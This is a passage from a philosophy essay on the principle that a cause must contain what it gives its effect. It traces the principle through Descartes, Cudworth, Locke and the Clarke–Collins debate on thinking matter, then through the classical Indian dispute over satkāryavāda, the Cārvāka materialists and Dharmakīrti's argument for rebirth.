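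That seems too strong. The ranking claim does lead to an infinite substance, but showing that this substance is intelligent requires the content claim or some further argument. In a follow-up argument, Descartes asks what caused his own existence. Since he thinks and has an idea of God, he says, his cause "must also itself be a thinking thing" and have the idea of all God's perfections. The ranking claim does not imply this, because bodies and minds are both finite substances on the scale of three degrees, so a body ranks high enough to produce a mind. Only the content claim rules that out, and a similar step appears later in Locke's argument about matter and thought.

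The content claim therefore matters more for the origin of mind, but Descartes supports it less well. He asks how a cause could give reality it did not possess, and this question is much more persuasive when "reality" means a degree of reality than when it means each particular feature of the effect.

Pierre Gassendi, a French priest and philosopher who wrote the fifth set of objections, attacked the content claim. He thought that the old saying about effects and causes was true of material causes but not of efficient ones, which are usually quite different in nature from their effects. The stone and timber of a house exist before the house does, but they don't exist in the builder. Christofidou (2018), in *Descartes: A Metaphysical Solution to the Mind–Body Relation*, quotes Descartes's reply that it makes no sense for the perfection of a form to exist beforehand in a material cause. Descartes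 was right about the house, since its design was in the builder's mind and not in the timber. But his answer works less well for things that nobody designed, such as a snowflake, whose six-sided shape is in neither the vapour nor the cold air that freezes it.

### Flies from sun, rain and earth

Mersenne's group also argued, as a counterexample, that flies and other animals, and plants, come from sun, rain and earth, which have no life. They held that life is nobler than any merely bodily way of existing, and concluded that an effect can get from its cause a reality that the cause lacks. Their biology was as mistaken as Aquinas's, but anyone who thinks that the first living things came from lifeless matter can raise the same objection without it.

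Descartes first denies that a fly has anything that lifeless bodies lack. In his view, animals have no reason and are complicated machines made of the same matter as everything else. He then adds that if animals do have some further perfection, it came from elsewhere, and sun, rain and earth are not their whole cause. He says it would be irrational to doubt something so evident merely because we have not found everything that goes into producing a fly.

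The claim that animals are machines fits Descartes's physics, in which he tried to explain how animal bodies could form from a chaos of particles. It is also a large concession, because it means the principle allows lifeless matter to produce every living thing except beings that reason. The claim depends on the assumption that flies feel nothing.

It is also hard to reconcile with his answer to Caterus, where he insisted that the intricacy of an imagined machine must exist in whatever caused the idea. A living fly is an intricate machine too, but rain and mud have no such intricacy. If intricacy is a perfection, the fly remains a counterexample unless it has some further cause. If it is not, the imagined machine does little to support the argument about God.

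So Descartes needs the further cause. But if we infer an unseen cause whenever an effect seems to exceed the known ones, nothing can count as a counterexample to the principle, as with Aquinas's tools. Such inferences are sometimes sound. In 1930 the physicist Wolfgang Pauli proposed an unseen particle, now called the neutrino, because energy seemed to vanish when certain atoms decayed, and experimenters detected it in 1956. But physicists had already measured the conservation of energy in many other cases, and the neutrino had effects of its own that they could look for. Descartes had no way to measure reality and no separate test for the missing cause of a fly, so his argument rests entirely on the natural light.

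Descartes also remarks that the objection would not occur to someone following the *Meditations* properly, because at that stage the reader has set aside all beliefs about material things. This may explain why he doesn't discuss flies in the Third Meditation, but it doesn't answer the objection. The principle is about all causes, so a fly that violated it would refute it once the reader accepted that flies exist.

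### How a wound can cause a pain

Descartes held that minds think and take up no space, while bodies take up space and do not think. He still believed that wounds cause pain. But if everything in a pain must already be in its cause, and bodies have nothing mental in them, it seems no wound could cause a pain. Scholars call this the heterogeneity problem.

The ranking claim is less of a problem, because a motion in the brain and a pain are both modes. Sepetyi cites some evidence that Descartes ranked minds above bodies, including a 1645 letter telling Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia that the soul is "much nobler" than the body. But Descartes wrote the letter five years after finishing the *Meditations*, and "nobler" need not mean a higher degree of reality.

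One proposed solution relies on what sensations represent. When someone sees a tree, the experience has the tree's shape objectively and the tree has it formally, so the tree could be the source of that content. But as Sepetyi points out, the tree acts on the mind only through motions in the brain, which the experience does not represent. The same difficulty arises for actions, because a decision to raise an arm starts brain processes that the person knows nothing about.

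Descartes returned to the subject in 1648, in his comments on a broadsheet by Regius, a former disciple. He now said that all ideas are innate, even those of pains, colours and sounds. He meant that the mind forms the idea of red, for example, by a power of its own, not that a newborn baby already sees red. In the passage that Gorham examines, Descartes argues that only motions reach the mind through the senses, and that people do not conceive these motions as they occur in the sense organs. The motions merely give the mind an occasion to form its ideas.

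Radner thinks that the heterogeneity problem is real and that making the brain only part of the cause does not solve it, because even a partial cause would have to contain something of the sensation. Broughton concludes that bodies have no causal role in sensation. Gorham defends a similar view and explains that the right sensations still come at the right times because God has arranged it.

According to Gorham, Schmaltz gives bodies a larger role. Bodies act on the mind, which then produces the idea, so they are remote but necessary causes. Gorham objects that this does not fit the text of 1648, in which the mind forms the idea and bodies provide only an occasion. De Rosa (2013), in *Descartes' Causal Principle and the Case of Body-to-Mind Causation*, rejects the common assumption that the principle requires a cause to be similar to its effect. Without that assumption, the dissimilarity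 between bodies and sensations is no reason to deny that bodies can cause sensations.

There is good evidence for De Rosa's view. In a letter of 1646 that Sepetyi quotes, Descartes calls it a false supposition that substances of different natures cannot act on each other. He also says in his *Optics* that ideas need not resemble the motions that cause them. But the argument of 1648 counts against her view. There Descartes infers from the unlikeness of motions and ideas that the ideas come from the mind, and that inference makes sense only if a cause must have something in common with its effect. Perhaps he never settled the matter.

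The appeal to innate ideas also threatens Descartes's proof in the Sixth Meditation that bodies exist. He had argued that sensory ideas seem to come from bodies, and that God would be a deceiver if they came from anywhere else. If the mind forms these ideas by itself, the proof may fail.

Pain is therefore a problem for anyone who uses the content claim to show that mind could not have come from matter. Either a motion in the nerves can produce pain, in which case something without thought produces something mental, or pain must come from the mind's own powers or from God. A defender might point out that causing a change in an existing mind is a much smaller thing than making a mind, but the content claim covers everything in the effect, including the pain.

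## Whether matter without thought can produce or make up a thinking being

Descartes used the containment principle mainly to argue from the idea of God to God's existence. Over the next seventy years, English philosophers used it to argue that matter alone could never have given rise to thinking beings, because matter has no thought in it. Ralph Cudworth and John Locke applied this argument mostly to what brings minds into existence, and Samuel Clarke applied it to what minds consist of.

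### Cudworth's use of "nothing from nothing"

The Cambridge philosopher Ralph Cudworth published *The True Intellectual System of the Universe* in 1678. His daughter, Damaris Masham, became a close friend of Locke, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ralph Cudworth*. Cudworth opposed an argument he nicknamed "the Achilles of the Atheists", that nothing can come from nothing, so no God can have created the world out of nothing.

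Duncan's *Locke, God, and Materialism* quotes the main passages of Cudworth's reply. Cudworth thought that theists and atheists agree that something has existed from eternity and caused everything else, but disagree about whether it was a perfect being or senseless matter. He accepted that nothing comes from nothing, but took this to mean that an efficient cause must have at least as much perfection as its effect and enough power to produce it. God meets both conditions, so God could create a world without any material to make it from, but senseless matter does not meet both. If matter as such has no understanding, Cudworth argued, then no motion or arrangement of atoms could produce a mind, because that mind would have come from nothing "in the Impossible Sense".

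Cudworth's principle is the graded version with the added requirement that a cause have power as well as perfection. Because it requires both, it avoids the triviality of the broad version. But he supported it no better than Descartes did. The claim that a mind's extra perfection would come from nothing assumes that no cause can produce something more perfect than itself, which the atheist denies.

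### Locke's argument

Locke framed the dispute in much the same way in *An Essay concerning Human Understanding* (1690), where the tenth chapter of Book IV tries to prove that God exists. The argument of sections 3 to 10 runs roughly as follows:

1. I exist, and I can perceive and know things.
2. Whatever begins to exist is produced by something else, because nothing cannot produce anything.
3. So something has existed from eternity, and it is the source of everything else.
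4. Whatever gets its existence from a source gets all its powers from that source, and the source must have those powers itself.
5. I began to exist, so my power to think came from the eternal source.
6. So the eternal source thinks.
7. Matter without thought does not think, so it is not the eternal source.

Connolly, in *Thinking Matter in Locke's Proof of God's Existence*, identifies step 4 as the containment premise and finds it in section 4 of the chapter. Locke writes there that a thing's powers must be "owing to, and received from the same Source" as its existence, which is only the first half of step 4. As Duncan points out, the second half, that the source must itself have the powers, is implicit there. The difference matters because the first half can be true without the second, as when a loaf owes its crust to an oven that has no crust. Locke states the second half only at the end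 of section 10, where he says that the first being cannot give a perfection that it does not have, either "actually in it self, or at least in a higher degree".

Locke's defence of step 2 rests on a confusion about grammar. Bennett (2005), in *God and Matter in Locke*, observes that Locke treats "nothing" as though it were the name of a thing too weak to produce a world. But saying that nothing caused an event means only that the event had no cause. Perhaps every event has a cause, but denying this is not a contradiction.

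Bennett finds a more serious mistake in step 3. Locke is entitled to conclude that something existed at every past time, but he concludes that one particular thing existed at every past time, which is a much stronger claim. A country may always have had a monarch without any one monarch having lived forever. Locke then infers, also without justification, that this one eternal thing caused all the others.

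The same slide affects step 6. If thinking beings can come only from thinking beings, then some thinking being or other has always existed, but it need not always have been the same one. There could have been an endless series of thinking parents and children, like the horses in Aristotle's world, with no eternal member. Connolly notes that Henry Lee made this objection in 1702, while Locke was still alive, and Leibniz made it too. As a partial excuse, Duncan suggests that Locke believed nobody disputed the existence of an eternal being, since atheists thought matter was one, so Locke put his effort into showing what the eternal being was like.

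The slide spoils the proof of God, but it does much less to help anyone who thinks minds came from mindless matter. They believe there was once no thinking being, so they have to reject even the weaker conclusion that there has always been some thinking being, which means rejecting step 4.

Connolly also describes a gap in Step 4. The source might have the power to think only eminently, in which case God could give creatures that power without thinking himself, just as, on the scholastic view, he makes bodies without being a body. Locke might answer that a "higher degree" of thought is still thought. But he also believed that God created matter, so by the same reasoning God would have a higher degree of solidity, which Locke would not have accepted. He could avoid this conclusion by denying that solidity is a perfection, but then his argument would depend on a list of perfections that he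 never gives.

Locke also gives a more intuitive argument in section 10. He asks the reader to imagine dividing matter as finely as possible and varying its shape and motion at will. The tiniest particles, he says, still only "knock, impel, and resist one another", as large bodies do, and no one would expect large bodies to produce thought by colliding. Bennett objects that Locke assumes physics will never discover anything beyond collisions, and that very small things differ from large ones only in size. Even if both assumptions were true, it would not follow that collisions cannot produce thought.

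The argument is also surprising coming from Locke, who elsewhere in the *Essay* criticises people for deciding that something is impossible because they cannot conceive how it happens. Duncan concludes that the argument must rest on the ranking of perfections: we cannot conceive of matter producing thought because a lesser thing cannot cause a greater one. Hanck (2022), in *Locke’s Composition Principle and the Argument for God’s Immateriality*, doubts that Locke could justify such a ranking. On Locke's account, our ideas of thinking and of solidity are simple and independent of each other, and nothing in either idea shows that thinking ranks higher.

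### Two senses of "produce"

In section 10 Locke writes that matter without thought, however it moves, "could never produce Thought". Most commentators have taken this as a denial that matter can think, but Connolly argues that they have misread "produce", which has two senses. In the earlier wave example, water produces a tsunami by making it up, and an earthquake produces it by bringing it about. Leather, string and rubber can likewise make up a shoe without manufacturing it. If Locke means "bring about", he denies only that unthinking matter could have been the original source of thinking beings, and a suitably arranged piece of matter might still be a thinking being.

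There is good evidence for this reading. Locke asks whether matter could produce thought "when before there was no such thing as Thought", a clause that would be pointless if he meant that matter can never think. He also compares matter's producing thought with nothing's producing matter. This comparison is plainly about origins, since no one supposes that matter is made up of nothing. In section 13 he considers the suggestion that the eternal thinking being is material, and replies, "Let it be so; it equally still follows, that there is a GOD." He then argues at length that God is not material, which he would not have needed to do if section 10 had already shown that matter cannot think. Duncan agrees with Connolly that section 10 is about efficient causes.

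The distinction lets Locke hold two views that seem to conflict. Earlier in Book IV, he had said that God could give to certain systems of senseless matter "some degrees of sense, perception, and thought". Locke called this "superaddition", and later defended the idea against Bishop Edward Stillingfleet. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anthony Collins* (2003) summarises the reply, God adds motion to matter, then the life of a rose or a peach tree, then the senses of an elephant, and Locke sees no reason why God could not add thought too.

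In 1693 Locke's friend William Molyneux told him that some readers saw a contradiction between this suggestion and the proof of God. But in section 10 Locke applies the containment principle to whatever produces a thinking being. If God gave thought to a human body, God would produce the thinking being and matter would make it up. The principle doesn't rule this out, because God has thought.

If arranged matter can think, however, it is hard to see why only a mind could have arranged it. Hanck quotes Matthew Stuart's version of this objection, which is that unguided matter could reach every arrangement possible for it, given unlimited time and any motions you like. Suppose a body needs only one more particle in place to become a thinking being, and a gust of wind moves it there. A defender of the principle could say that the wind was only part of the cause. But if the other causes were also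 mindless, then either mindless things produced a thinker or the arrangement was never enough to make one.

Connolly thinks Locke has an answer in section 17. Unguided motions might produce some thoughts, but these would be "accidental, and limited", with nothing like the wisdom of God or even the orderly thinking of human beings. Hanck objects that this argument no longer relies on the containment principle. The principle was supposed to show that a mindless source could not produce any thought, whereas the new argument shows at most that such a source would not produce good thinking.

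Hanck is right about that, but the argument in section 17 is still interesting. Bennett considers it the best thing in the chapter and suggests that it is about purpose, which thinking beings have and blindly moving matter lacks. He still rejects it, because a purposeful action can also have a complete chemical explanation. The chemistry of the nerves and muscles explains why a person's arm reaches up to a branch, and so does the person's desire for an apple. Locke had some reason to suspect this. He thought that plants work by "bare mechanism" and that even oysters have some dim perception, but it is not obvious that an oyster pursues its ends in a way that an oak tree does not.

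### How much Locke left open

Duncan and Connolly disagree about whether matter could think just because of how its parts are arranged. Connolly holds that nothing in the chapter rules this out. On this reading, when God superadds thought, God may only be arranging the particles in the right way and setting them moving. Connolly can say this partly because he states Locke's principle in terms of powers: whatever makes a thing that can think must itself be able to think. God can think, so God meets this requirement even if all God does is arrange particles.

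As Duncan states the principle, something less perfect cannot give rise to something more perfect. Any arrangement of unthinking particles is less perfect than thought, so it could not explain thought, even if God arranged the particles. Duncan therefore concludes that superaddition is more likely to be a direct act of God's will, which gives matter a power that its own nature could not explain.

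The most important passage is in section 16, where Locke writes that unthinking particles, however they are put together, gain only "a new relation of Position", which cannot give them thought and knowledge. Connolly suggests that position might give matter thought without giving it both thought *and* knowledge, just as a vending machine might sell root beer but not both root beer and root beer floats. He also suggests that Locke may be denying thought only to the individual particles, not to the system they form. These readings stretch Locke's words, as Connolly admits they may seem to, and Duncan's reading of the section is more natural.

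But it has a drawback, as Duncan partly recognises. Locke's principle in section 10 is about what can bring a perfection into existence, while in section 16 he applies something similar to what can make up a thing that has the perfection. Someone could accept the principle for causes and reject it for parts, so applying it to parts needs a separate argument.

Hanck believes that Locke was relying on the principle that a thinking thing must either have no parts or have at least one part that thinks. Hanck finds this principle in Locke's remark in section 14 that it is as hard to get a thinking being out of unthinking particles as "an extended Being, out of unextended Parts". On this view, God could superadd thought to matter only by making some of the particles think. This reading fits section 14 well, but it fits less well with Locke's talk of giving thought to a *system* of matter. Locke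 also never states the principle in general terms, though Samuel Clarke did.

### Clarke's argument about parts

Clarke was a clergyman and a leading defender of Newton's physics. In 1706 he wrote a public letter against Henry Dodwell, a biblical scholar who believed that the soul is not naturally immortal. Anthony Collins, a wealthy freethinker who had been a friend of Locke in Locke's last years, replied on Dodwell's side. The exchange lasted until 1708 and ran to more than 400 pages (Attfield 1977, *Clarke, Collins and Compounds*).

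Clarke's argument is about what minds consist of:

1. Every quality that really belongs to a material whole is the sum of qualities of the same kind in its parts.
2. Matter always has parts.
3. So if a brain were conscious, its consciousness would be the sum of the consciousnesses of its parts.
4. The parts of a brain are not conscious, and if they were, there would be a crowd of conscious beings and not one.
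5. So a brain is not conscious, and neither is any other material whole.

Clarke concludes that consciousness belongs to an immaterial soul. Step 1 is plausible for some qualities. The height of a wall is the sum of the heights of its bricks and layers of mortar, and the weight of a horse and cart is the sum of their weights. Clarke also asks us to imagine several hundred particles lying a mile apart, which obviously do not form one conscious being. He thinks that bringing them together until they touched would not make them "any whit less truly distinct beings", so he cannot see how any arrangement could turn them into one conscious thing.

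Many qualities do not seem to add up in this way, so Clarke sorted qualities into three groups. Size and motion really belong to bodies, and they do add up. Tastes, sounds and felt heat are effects of bodies on a perceiver, so they belong to the perceiver. Magnetism and gravity are only names for the effects of certain motions or, in the case of gravity, for God's continual action on matter. Clarke put consciousness in the first group because it is certainly real and belongs to the conscious being.

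This protects step 1, but it has a serious drawback. Whenever a whole seems to have a quality that its parts lack, Clarke says that the quality belongs to something else or does not really exist.

### Collins's replies

Collins began with a rose, which can cause a sweet smell although none of its particles can do so alone. Barham and Keck's *Does Matter Think?* reprints a 1707 passage in which Collins develops the idea. He complains that Clarke has only listed the kinds of quality we know of, and has not shown that there can be no others. When particles with different powers unite, the resulting power may be unlike any of theirs. A body made of such particles can taste sweet, and it loses this power when they separate. The particles of a brain might contribute to thinking in the same way, without being conscious beforehand.

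Collins also answers the charge that consciousness would then come from nothing. He argues that the different powers in the parts would cause the new power by uniting, so it would not be an effect without a cause. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that emergence breaks the rule that every effect has a cause. It does not satisfy someone who requires the cause to contain what it gives, but that person needs a further argument for this requirement.

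The eye is a better example to use against Clarke than smells and tastes, which he could say exist only in the person who smells or tastes. Collins pointed out that however we divide a piece of matter, the pieces still have size, whereas a change to the smallest part of an eye can end its power to see. So the power to see is not spread through the eye's parts as size is. Clarke replied that this power is not a real quality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wavered on this, perhaps because he could tell how implausible it was.

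Collins's most careful reply depends on what "of the same kind" means in step 1. He distinguishes "numerical" powers, which are specific, from "generical" powers, which are general. Roundness is a numerical power that falls under the generical power of shape. The parts of a round body have some shape but are not round. Similarly, a musical instrument can make a harmonious sound that none of its parts can make alone, but the instrument and its parts all move.

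If "the same kind" means the same specific quality, step 1 is false, because roundness is not a sum of roundnesses. If it means the same general quality, Collins accepts step 1 but denies that it counts against his view. He thought consciousness might be a specific kind of motion, in which case the parts of a conscious brain would need to move but would not need to be conscious.

Clarke answered that his argument never needed the narrow sense. An arc is not a circle, but every arc of a circle satisfies the same equation as the whole, which is enough to make them the same kind of thing. The instrument's harmony is sound in the listener's mind, made up of sounds, and motion in the instrument, made up of the motions of its parts. Consciousness is different because it does not belong even to the same general category as motion, and Clarke held that adding up any number of motions would produce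 only motion.

This is a strong answer to Collins's examples, but it weakens step 1. Clarke needs "the same kind" to be broad enough to group arcs with circles and strings with harmonies, but narrow enough to separate motion from consciousness. Many people feel that there is a natural boundary exactly there, and they may be right. The present-day philosopher Galen Strawson relies on a similar thought to argue that the basic parts of matter must have experience. But step 1 does not specify where the boundary lies. Clarke's real premise is that consciousness is not a kind of motion, which Collins denied.

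### Who won

Attfield judges that Collins did worse in the debate as the two men conducted it. Both accepted that the qualities of a whole are of the same general kind as those of its parts, and Collins never made it plausible that consciousness is a kind of motion. His concession must have looked like defeat to readers of the time.

Collins's best objection concerned the soul. Clarke thought that whatever exists must be somewhere, and he seems to have accepted that the soul takes up space. But if the soul takes up space, it appears to have parts, and by Clarke's own argument a thing with parts could not be conscious. Clarke replied that the soul might be extended and yet impossible to divide, like space itself. Collins could then say that God might have made some matter impossible to divide too.

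But Attfield rejects Clarke's first premise. He restates it as the claim that we can deduce qualities of a whole from qualities of the same sort in its parts, given a description of how the parts fit together. This works for heights and weights, but not for a horse's power to run, because no one can explain that power by finding smaller powers to run in the horse's nerves and muscles. It also fails for a clock, whose springs and cogs do not each tell a little of the time.

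Attfield adds that a set of parts could, without contradiction, be arranged like a clock and fail to tell the time. That is true but shows less than he suggests, because we can work out from the laws that govern springs and cogs that the hands will go round at a steady rate. Telling the time is therefore weakly emergent, and a horse's running probably is too. These examples refute the claim that wholes have only the same specific qualities as their parts, but they do not show that consciousness could arise in the same way. Attfield himself concludes that consciousness is an irreducible quality of a living animal or person, and not, as Collins believed, of a brain.

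Marleen Rozemond thinks Clarke won his exchange with Collins. Her paper *Can Matter Think?* treats it as an unusually detailed discussion of emergence, which Clarke rejects because he holds that a whole's real qualities must resemble those of its parts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports her view, Collins gave up the crucial point when he agreed that all general powers obey this rule. He could then no longer say that consciousness is something new that emerges from matter, and had to say that it is a form of motion, a theory she finds unattractive. She thinks he could have rejected any requirement that causes resemble their effects, as Hume later did, but did not do so.

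The encyclopedia entry disagrees. Collins said he introduced his distinction to expose an ambiguity in Clarke's argument, which suggests he was not conceding the point. Uzgalis (2013), in *Notes to Anthony Collins*, credits him with the view that causes and effects need not have anything in common. The entry also points to a later reply in which Collins, borrowing from Locke, argues that the rule that like comes from like shows that matter could not have made an eternal mind, but that an omnipotent God can override the rule and make matter think.

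Rozemond seems right that Collins's position changed in substance, whatever he intended. At first he said that different powers could combine into something of a new kind. He later treated consciousness as a specific form of motion, which makes it no more of a new kind than roundness is. The appeal to God does not restore his original view, because it makes consciousness depend on an exception to the rule rather than on what matter can do when its parts unite. The theory that consciousness is a form of motion, though unattractive, may still be true. Clarke relied on his readers to find it incredible and did not refute it.

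### Why the two claims are independent

Locke's argument in section 10 and Clarke's argument against Collins depend on different claims:

- The claim about causes: whatever brings a thing about must already have, formally or eminently, what it gives.
- The claim about parts: every real quality of a whole is the sum of qualities of the same kind in its parts.

Neither the claim about causes nor the claim about parts follows from the other. Two cases show this, though both may be impossible for other reasons. Suppose first that God arranges unthinking particles into a body that thinks as a whole. This fits the claim about causes, because God thinks, but it violates the claim about parts, because none of the particles does. Now suppose that lightning strikes a lifeless pond and causes a soul with no parts to begin to exist. This fits the claim about parts, because the soul has no unthinking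 parts, but it violates the claim about causes, because neither the lightning nor the pond had a mind or anything greater.

Producing a thinking being and making one up are easy to confuse when the same matter does both. In the usual account of how minds began, unthinking matter produced the first thinking beings and also composed them. A defender of the containment principle might try to cover both cases by counting a thing's parts among its causes, but Descartes, in his reply to Gassendi, refused to apply the principle to material causes.

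If "the same kind" in the claim about parts means the same specific quality, the claim rules out every emergent property, and a traffic jam refutes it. If it means the same general kind, the claim allows traffic jams, which consist of the positions and speeds of cars, and rules out only wholes that have an entirely new kind of quality. Strong emergentists think experience is such a quality.

The claim about causes allows even that. If God gave experience to a body whose parts had none, the body would have a new kind of quality, but no cause would have given what it lacked. The containment principle conflicts with the emergence of mind only if we also assume that mindless things were the whole cause. For the same reason, Collins's examples of round bodies and musical instruments do not refute the principle by themselves. They show that a whole can have what its parts lack, but the instrument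 had a maker who had its design in mind.

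## Whether the effect already exists in its material: the dispute in classical India

Descartes refused to apply his principle to the material that makes up a thing. Many centuries earlier, philosophers in classical India argued about that case in their own terms. They often asked whether a pot exists in the clay before the potter makes it.

The Sāṃkhya school held that an effect already exists in its material cause in a latent form, a doctrine called *satkāryavāda*. The allied Nyāya and Vaiśeṣika schools defended the opposite doctrine, *asatkāryavāda*. *Beyond Production and Manifestation* (Sharma, 2025) defines it as the view that effects do not exist in their causes beforehand, and that causes must produce them anew.

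Sāṃkhya philosophers used their doctrine to argue from the visible world back to an original, unconscious matter in which everything physical had been latent. They held that nothing had ever produced consciousness, so they did not use the doctrine to explain it.

### The five reasons

The school's basic text, the *Sāṃkhyakārikā*, probably dates from the fourth or fifth century. Its ninth verse gives five reasons for the doctrine, which the tenth-century commentator Vācaspati Miśra explains in the *Tattva-Kaumudi*:

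1. Nothing can produce what does not exist.
2. A cause has a definite relation to its effect.
3. Not everything comes from everything.
4. A cause can make only what it has the power to make.
5. An effect has the same nature as its cause.

Vācaspati supports the claim that nothing can produce the non-existent by saying that even a thousand artists could not make blue yellow. His positive examples, in the Oriental Book Agency's *Tattva Kaumudi*, are pressing oil from sesame seeds, pounding rice out of its husks, and milking a cow. These suit Sāṃkhya well, because the oil is already in the seed and the press only releases it. Curd, another stock example, is harder for Sāṃkhya to explain, because its sourness and firmness were not in the milk. Bacteria turn the milk's sugar into acid, which makes the proteins already in the milk clump together.

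Vācaspati also argues that non-existence can't be a property of a jar, since a jar must exist to have properties. His argument resembles Locke's mistake of treating "nothing" as the name of a thing, because it wrongly assumes that someone who says the jar does not exist yet is describing a jar.

Vācaspati combines the appeals to a definite relation and to order in nature. He reasons that a cause produces only what it is related to, and that nothing can be related to something that does not exist. If causes could produce unrelated effects, every effect would arise from every cause. The Buddhist philosopher Śāntarakṣita reports a more practical version of the Sāṃkhya argument in his eighth-century *Tattvasangraha*. People who want rice sow only paddy seed, which would be odd if rice were equally absent from everything. But this argument has the same limit as Lucretius's argument from order.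 It shows only that paddy seed differs from other seeds in some way, and the difference need not be that it already contains rice.

An opponent could say that the difference is a power. Vācaspati asks whether this power works on everything or only on its own effect. If it works on everything, causes no longer have particular effects. If it works only on its own effect, he argues, it must be connected with that effect, so the effect must already exist. But a power can be specific to an effect that doesn't exist. A bell mould can shape only bells, even if nobody ever casts one. A Sāṃkhya philosopher could reply that "latent" means only that this power is present, but the doctrine would then be as trivial as the broad version of the containment principle, which accepts virtual possession.

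Vācaspati uses cloth as an example of an effect that shares its cause's nature. He argues that cloth is not a different thing from its yarns because it exists in them, whereas a cow, which is different from a horse, never exists in one. An opponent objects that cloth can cover things and yarns cannot. Vācaspati answers that each bearer of a palanquin, a covered seat carried on poles, can show the way alone, but the bearers can carry it only together.

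This is a good answer, but it involves a large concession, because the power to carry the palanquin is emergent. If a latent effect can have powers that its separate parts lack, *satkāryavāda* is compatible with weak emergence. In *The last reason for satkaryavāda*, Johannes Bronkhorst doubts that the identity of cloth and threads adds much support to the doctrine. One reason for doubt is that the threads existed before the weaver started work, but their woven arrangement did not.

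### What the potter adds

The Nyāya philosophers objected that if the pot were already in the clay, the potter would have nothing to do. Vācaspati knew this as the charge of "doing what is already done". Sāṃkhya philosophers answered that the potter makes the latent pot manifest, as a press brings out the oil already in the seeds.

This only moves the question to the manifestation, a difficulty Vācaspati himself raises with the example of cloth. If the cloth's manifestation did not exist before the weaver began, then something that did not exist has come into being, which Sāṃkhya says is impossible. If it did exist, the weaver's work was unnecessary. And if the weaver had to make the manifestation manifest, the same question arises about that further manifestation, and so on without end.

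Vācaspati replies that both theories face the objection. Nyāya philosophers say that the weaver produces new cloth, but they too must say whether the production existed beforehand. If it did not, it seems to need a production of its own, which starts another endless series.

The Sāṃkhya philosopher is in the harder position, however. A Nyāya philosopher can say that the production is simply the cloth's coming to exist, and that this is new, since *asatkāryavāda* allows new things. The Sāṃkhya philosopher has to explain what the weaver does without admitting that anything new results. The natural way out is to admit that the arrangement of the threads is new. The Sāṃkhya doctrine is then only that making things rearranges existing material, which hardly anyone would deny of pots and cloth. This doesn't imply that whatever a thing can do was already present in its material.

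*Satkāryavāda* also leaves open what the original cause was like. *A Śaiva interpretation of the satkāryavāda* (Ratié 2014) discusses Utpaladeva, a tenth-century philosopher who worshipped the god Śiva and believed that everything is ultimately consciousness. Utpaladeva accepted the Sāṃkhya principle that effects exist beforehand, but used it to support this idealism, whereas Sāṃkhya philosophers had used it to argue that unconscious matter exists. The present-day scholar Timalsina also favours manifestation, as an alternative to both panpsychism and strong emergence, and argues that it leaves room for cosmopsychism, the view that the universe as a whole is conscious. Cosmopsychism would satisfy the containment principle, but each person's mind still appears at a particular time, which again raises the question of whether its manifestation is new.

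### Intoxicating power

The Cārvākas, the materialists of classical India, denied that there are souls or future lives. Their works survive only in fragments, many in their opponents' books. Ganeri (2011), in *Emergentisms, Ancient and Modern*, translates a reconstruction of their founding text, which tradition attributes to Bṛhaspati. According to this text, earth, fire, air and water are what is real, and consciousness forms from them just as the power to intoxicate forms from fermenting ingredients. Ganeri thinks Bṛhaspati lived no later than about 200 CE, while Coseru (2017), in *Consciousness and Causal Emergence*, dates the text to the eighth century.

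Barley and water do not make anyone drunk, but beer does. Like Lucretius's laughing man, this example counts against the strict version of the containment principle. It is less helpful as an analogy for consciousness arising from matter. Yeast makes alcohol by rearranging the atoms in sugar, and chemists can explain how alcohol affects nerve cells, so its power to affect them is at most weakly emergent. The drinker is also already conscious, so the example shows that matter can alter a mind without showing that it can produce one.

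Vācaspati, who wrote commentaries for several schools, also attacked the liquor analogy. He argued that every part of the liquor has a little of the power to intoxicate, so every part of the body should think a little. Ganeri quotes his comparison of these many thinkers to birds tied to one cord, which get nowhere because they try to fly in different directions. Clarke later made a similar objection to conscious particles. A Cārvāka could answer that the analogy is with the barley and water before they ferment, which do not intoxicate at all, and not with sips of the finished beer, which intoxicate slightly.

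### Awareness only from earlier awareness

The Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who probably worked in the seventh century, gave the best-known reply to the Cārvākas. Hayes (1993), in *Dharmakīrti on punarbhava*, explains that Dharmakīrti took up the subject while defending the Buddha's authority. Dharmakīrti held that the Buddha was trustworthy because he had practised compassion over many lifetimes, which would be impossible if consciousness depended on the body and ended with it.

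Dharmakīrti's argument can be set out as follows:

1. Whatever comes into being has, among its causes, an earlier thing of the same kind.
2. Each moment of awareness comes into being.
3. So each moment of awareness has an earlier moment of awareness among its causes.
4. The first moment of awareness in a person's present life has no earlier one in that life.
5. So it has one in a previous life.

The same reasoning applies to the previous life, so awareness never began. Locke overlooked this possibility when he argued from human thought to an eternal thinker, God, on the principle that thought comes only from thought. Dharmakīrti accepted an endless series of passing thoughts and rejected the idea of an eternal god who reveals truths, so the same principle led him to rebirth.

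The principle in step 1 is close to the strict version, but it does not require the effect to exist in its cause, and it allows for other causes. In *Consciousness and Causality*, Coseru illustrates this with an acorn, which can grow only into an oak, and soil, which could support many kinds of tree. On this account, the body supports awareness as soil supports a tree, and earlier awareness corresponds to the acorn.

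Coseru illustrates the rule that like comes from like with calves from cows and yoghurt from milk. He treats the caterpillar that becomes a butterfly as an exception that proves the rule. But if the rule has exceptions, the first mind could be another. It is also unclear what counts as the same kind. Yoghurt and milk differ in taste and texture, and if they are still alike enough, a defender of the rule needs to explain why a living body and a thought are not. Clarke's phrase "qualities of the same kind" raises the same problem.

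The Cārvākas used the requirement that a cause resemble its effect to argue against rebirth. In a passage that Coseru translates from Śāntarakṣita, they argue that streams of awareness in two bodies can't be cause and effect, any more than the awareness of a cow and that of a horse can. This is awkward for anyone who believes that an animal can be reborn as a human. A Buddhist can reply that both streams are the same kind of thing, awareness, but step 1 rules out less when "kind" is applied more broadly.

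Dharmakīrti also offers evidence that thought does not depend on the body. A person can lose any one of the senses and still think, whereas a change of mood alters how the senses work. Hayes finds a glaring oversight here, because thinking might depend on another organ. Several Buddhist schools believed it depended on the heart. General anaesthetics, which act on the brain and can remove awareness altogether, are now much stronger evidence that thought depends on the body than anything the Cārvākas had.

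This evidence doesn't refute step 1, since awareness could need both a working brain and an earlier moment of awareness. But it makes the gap between lives harder to explain. On Dharmakīrti's account, awareness must pass from a dead body to a new one, and a dead brain can't support it in the meantime.

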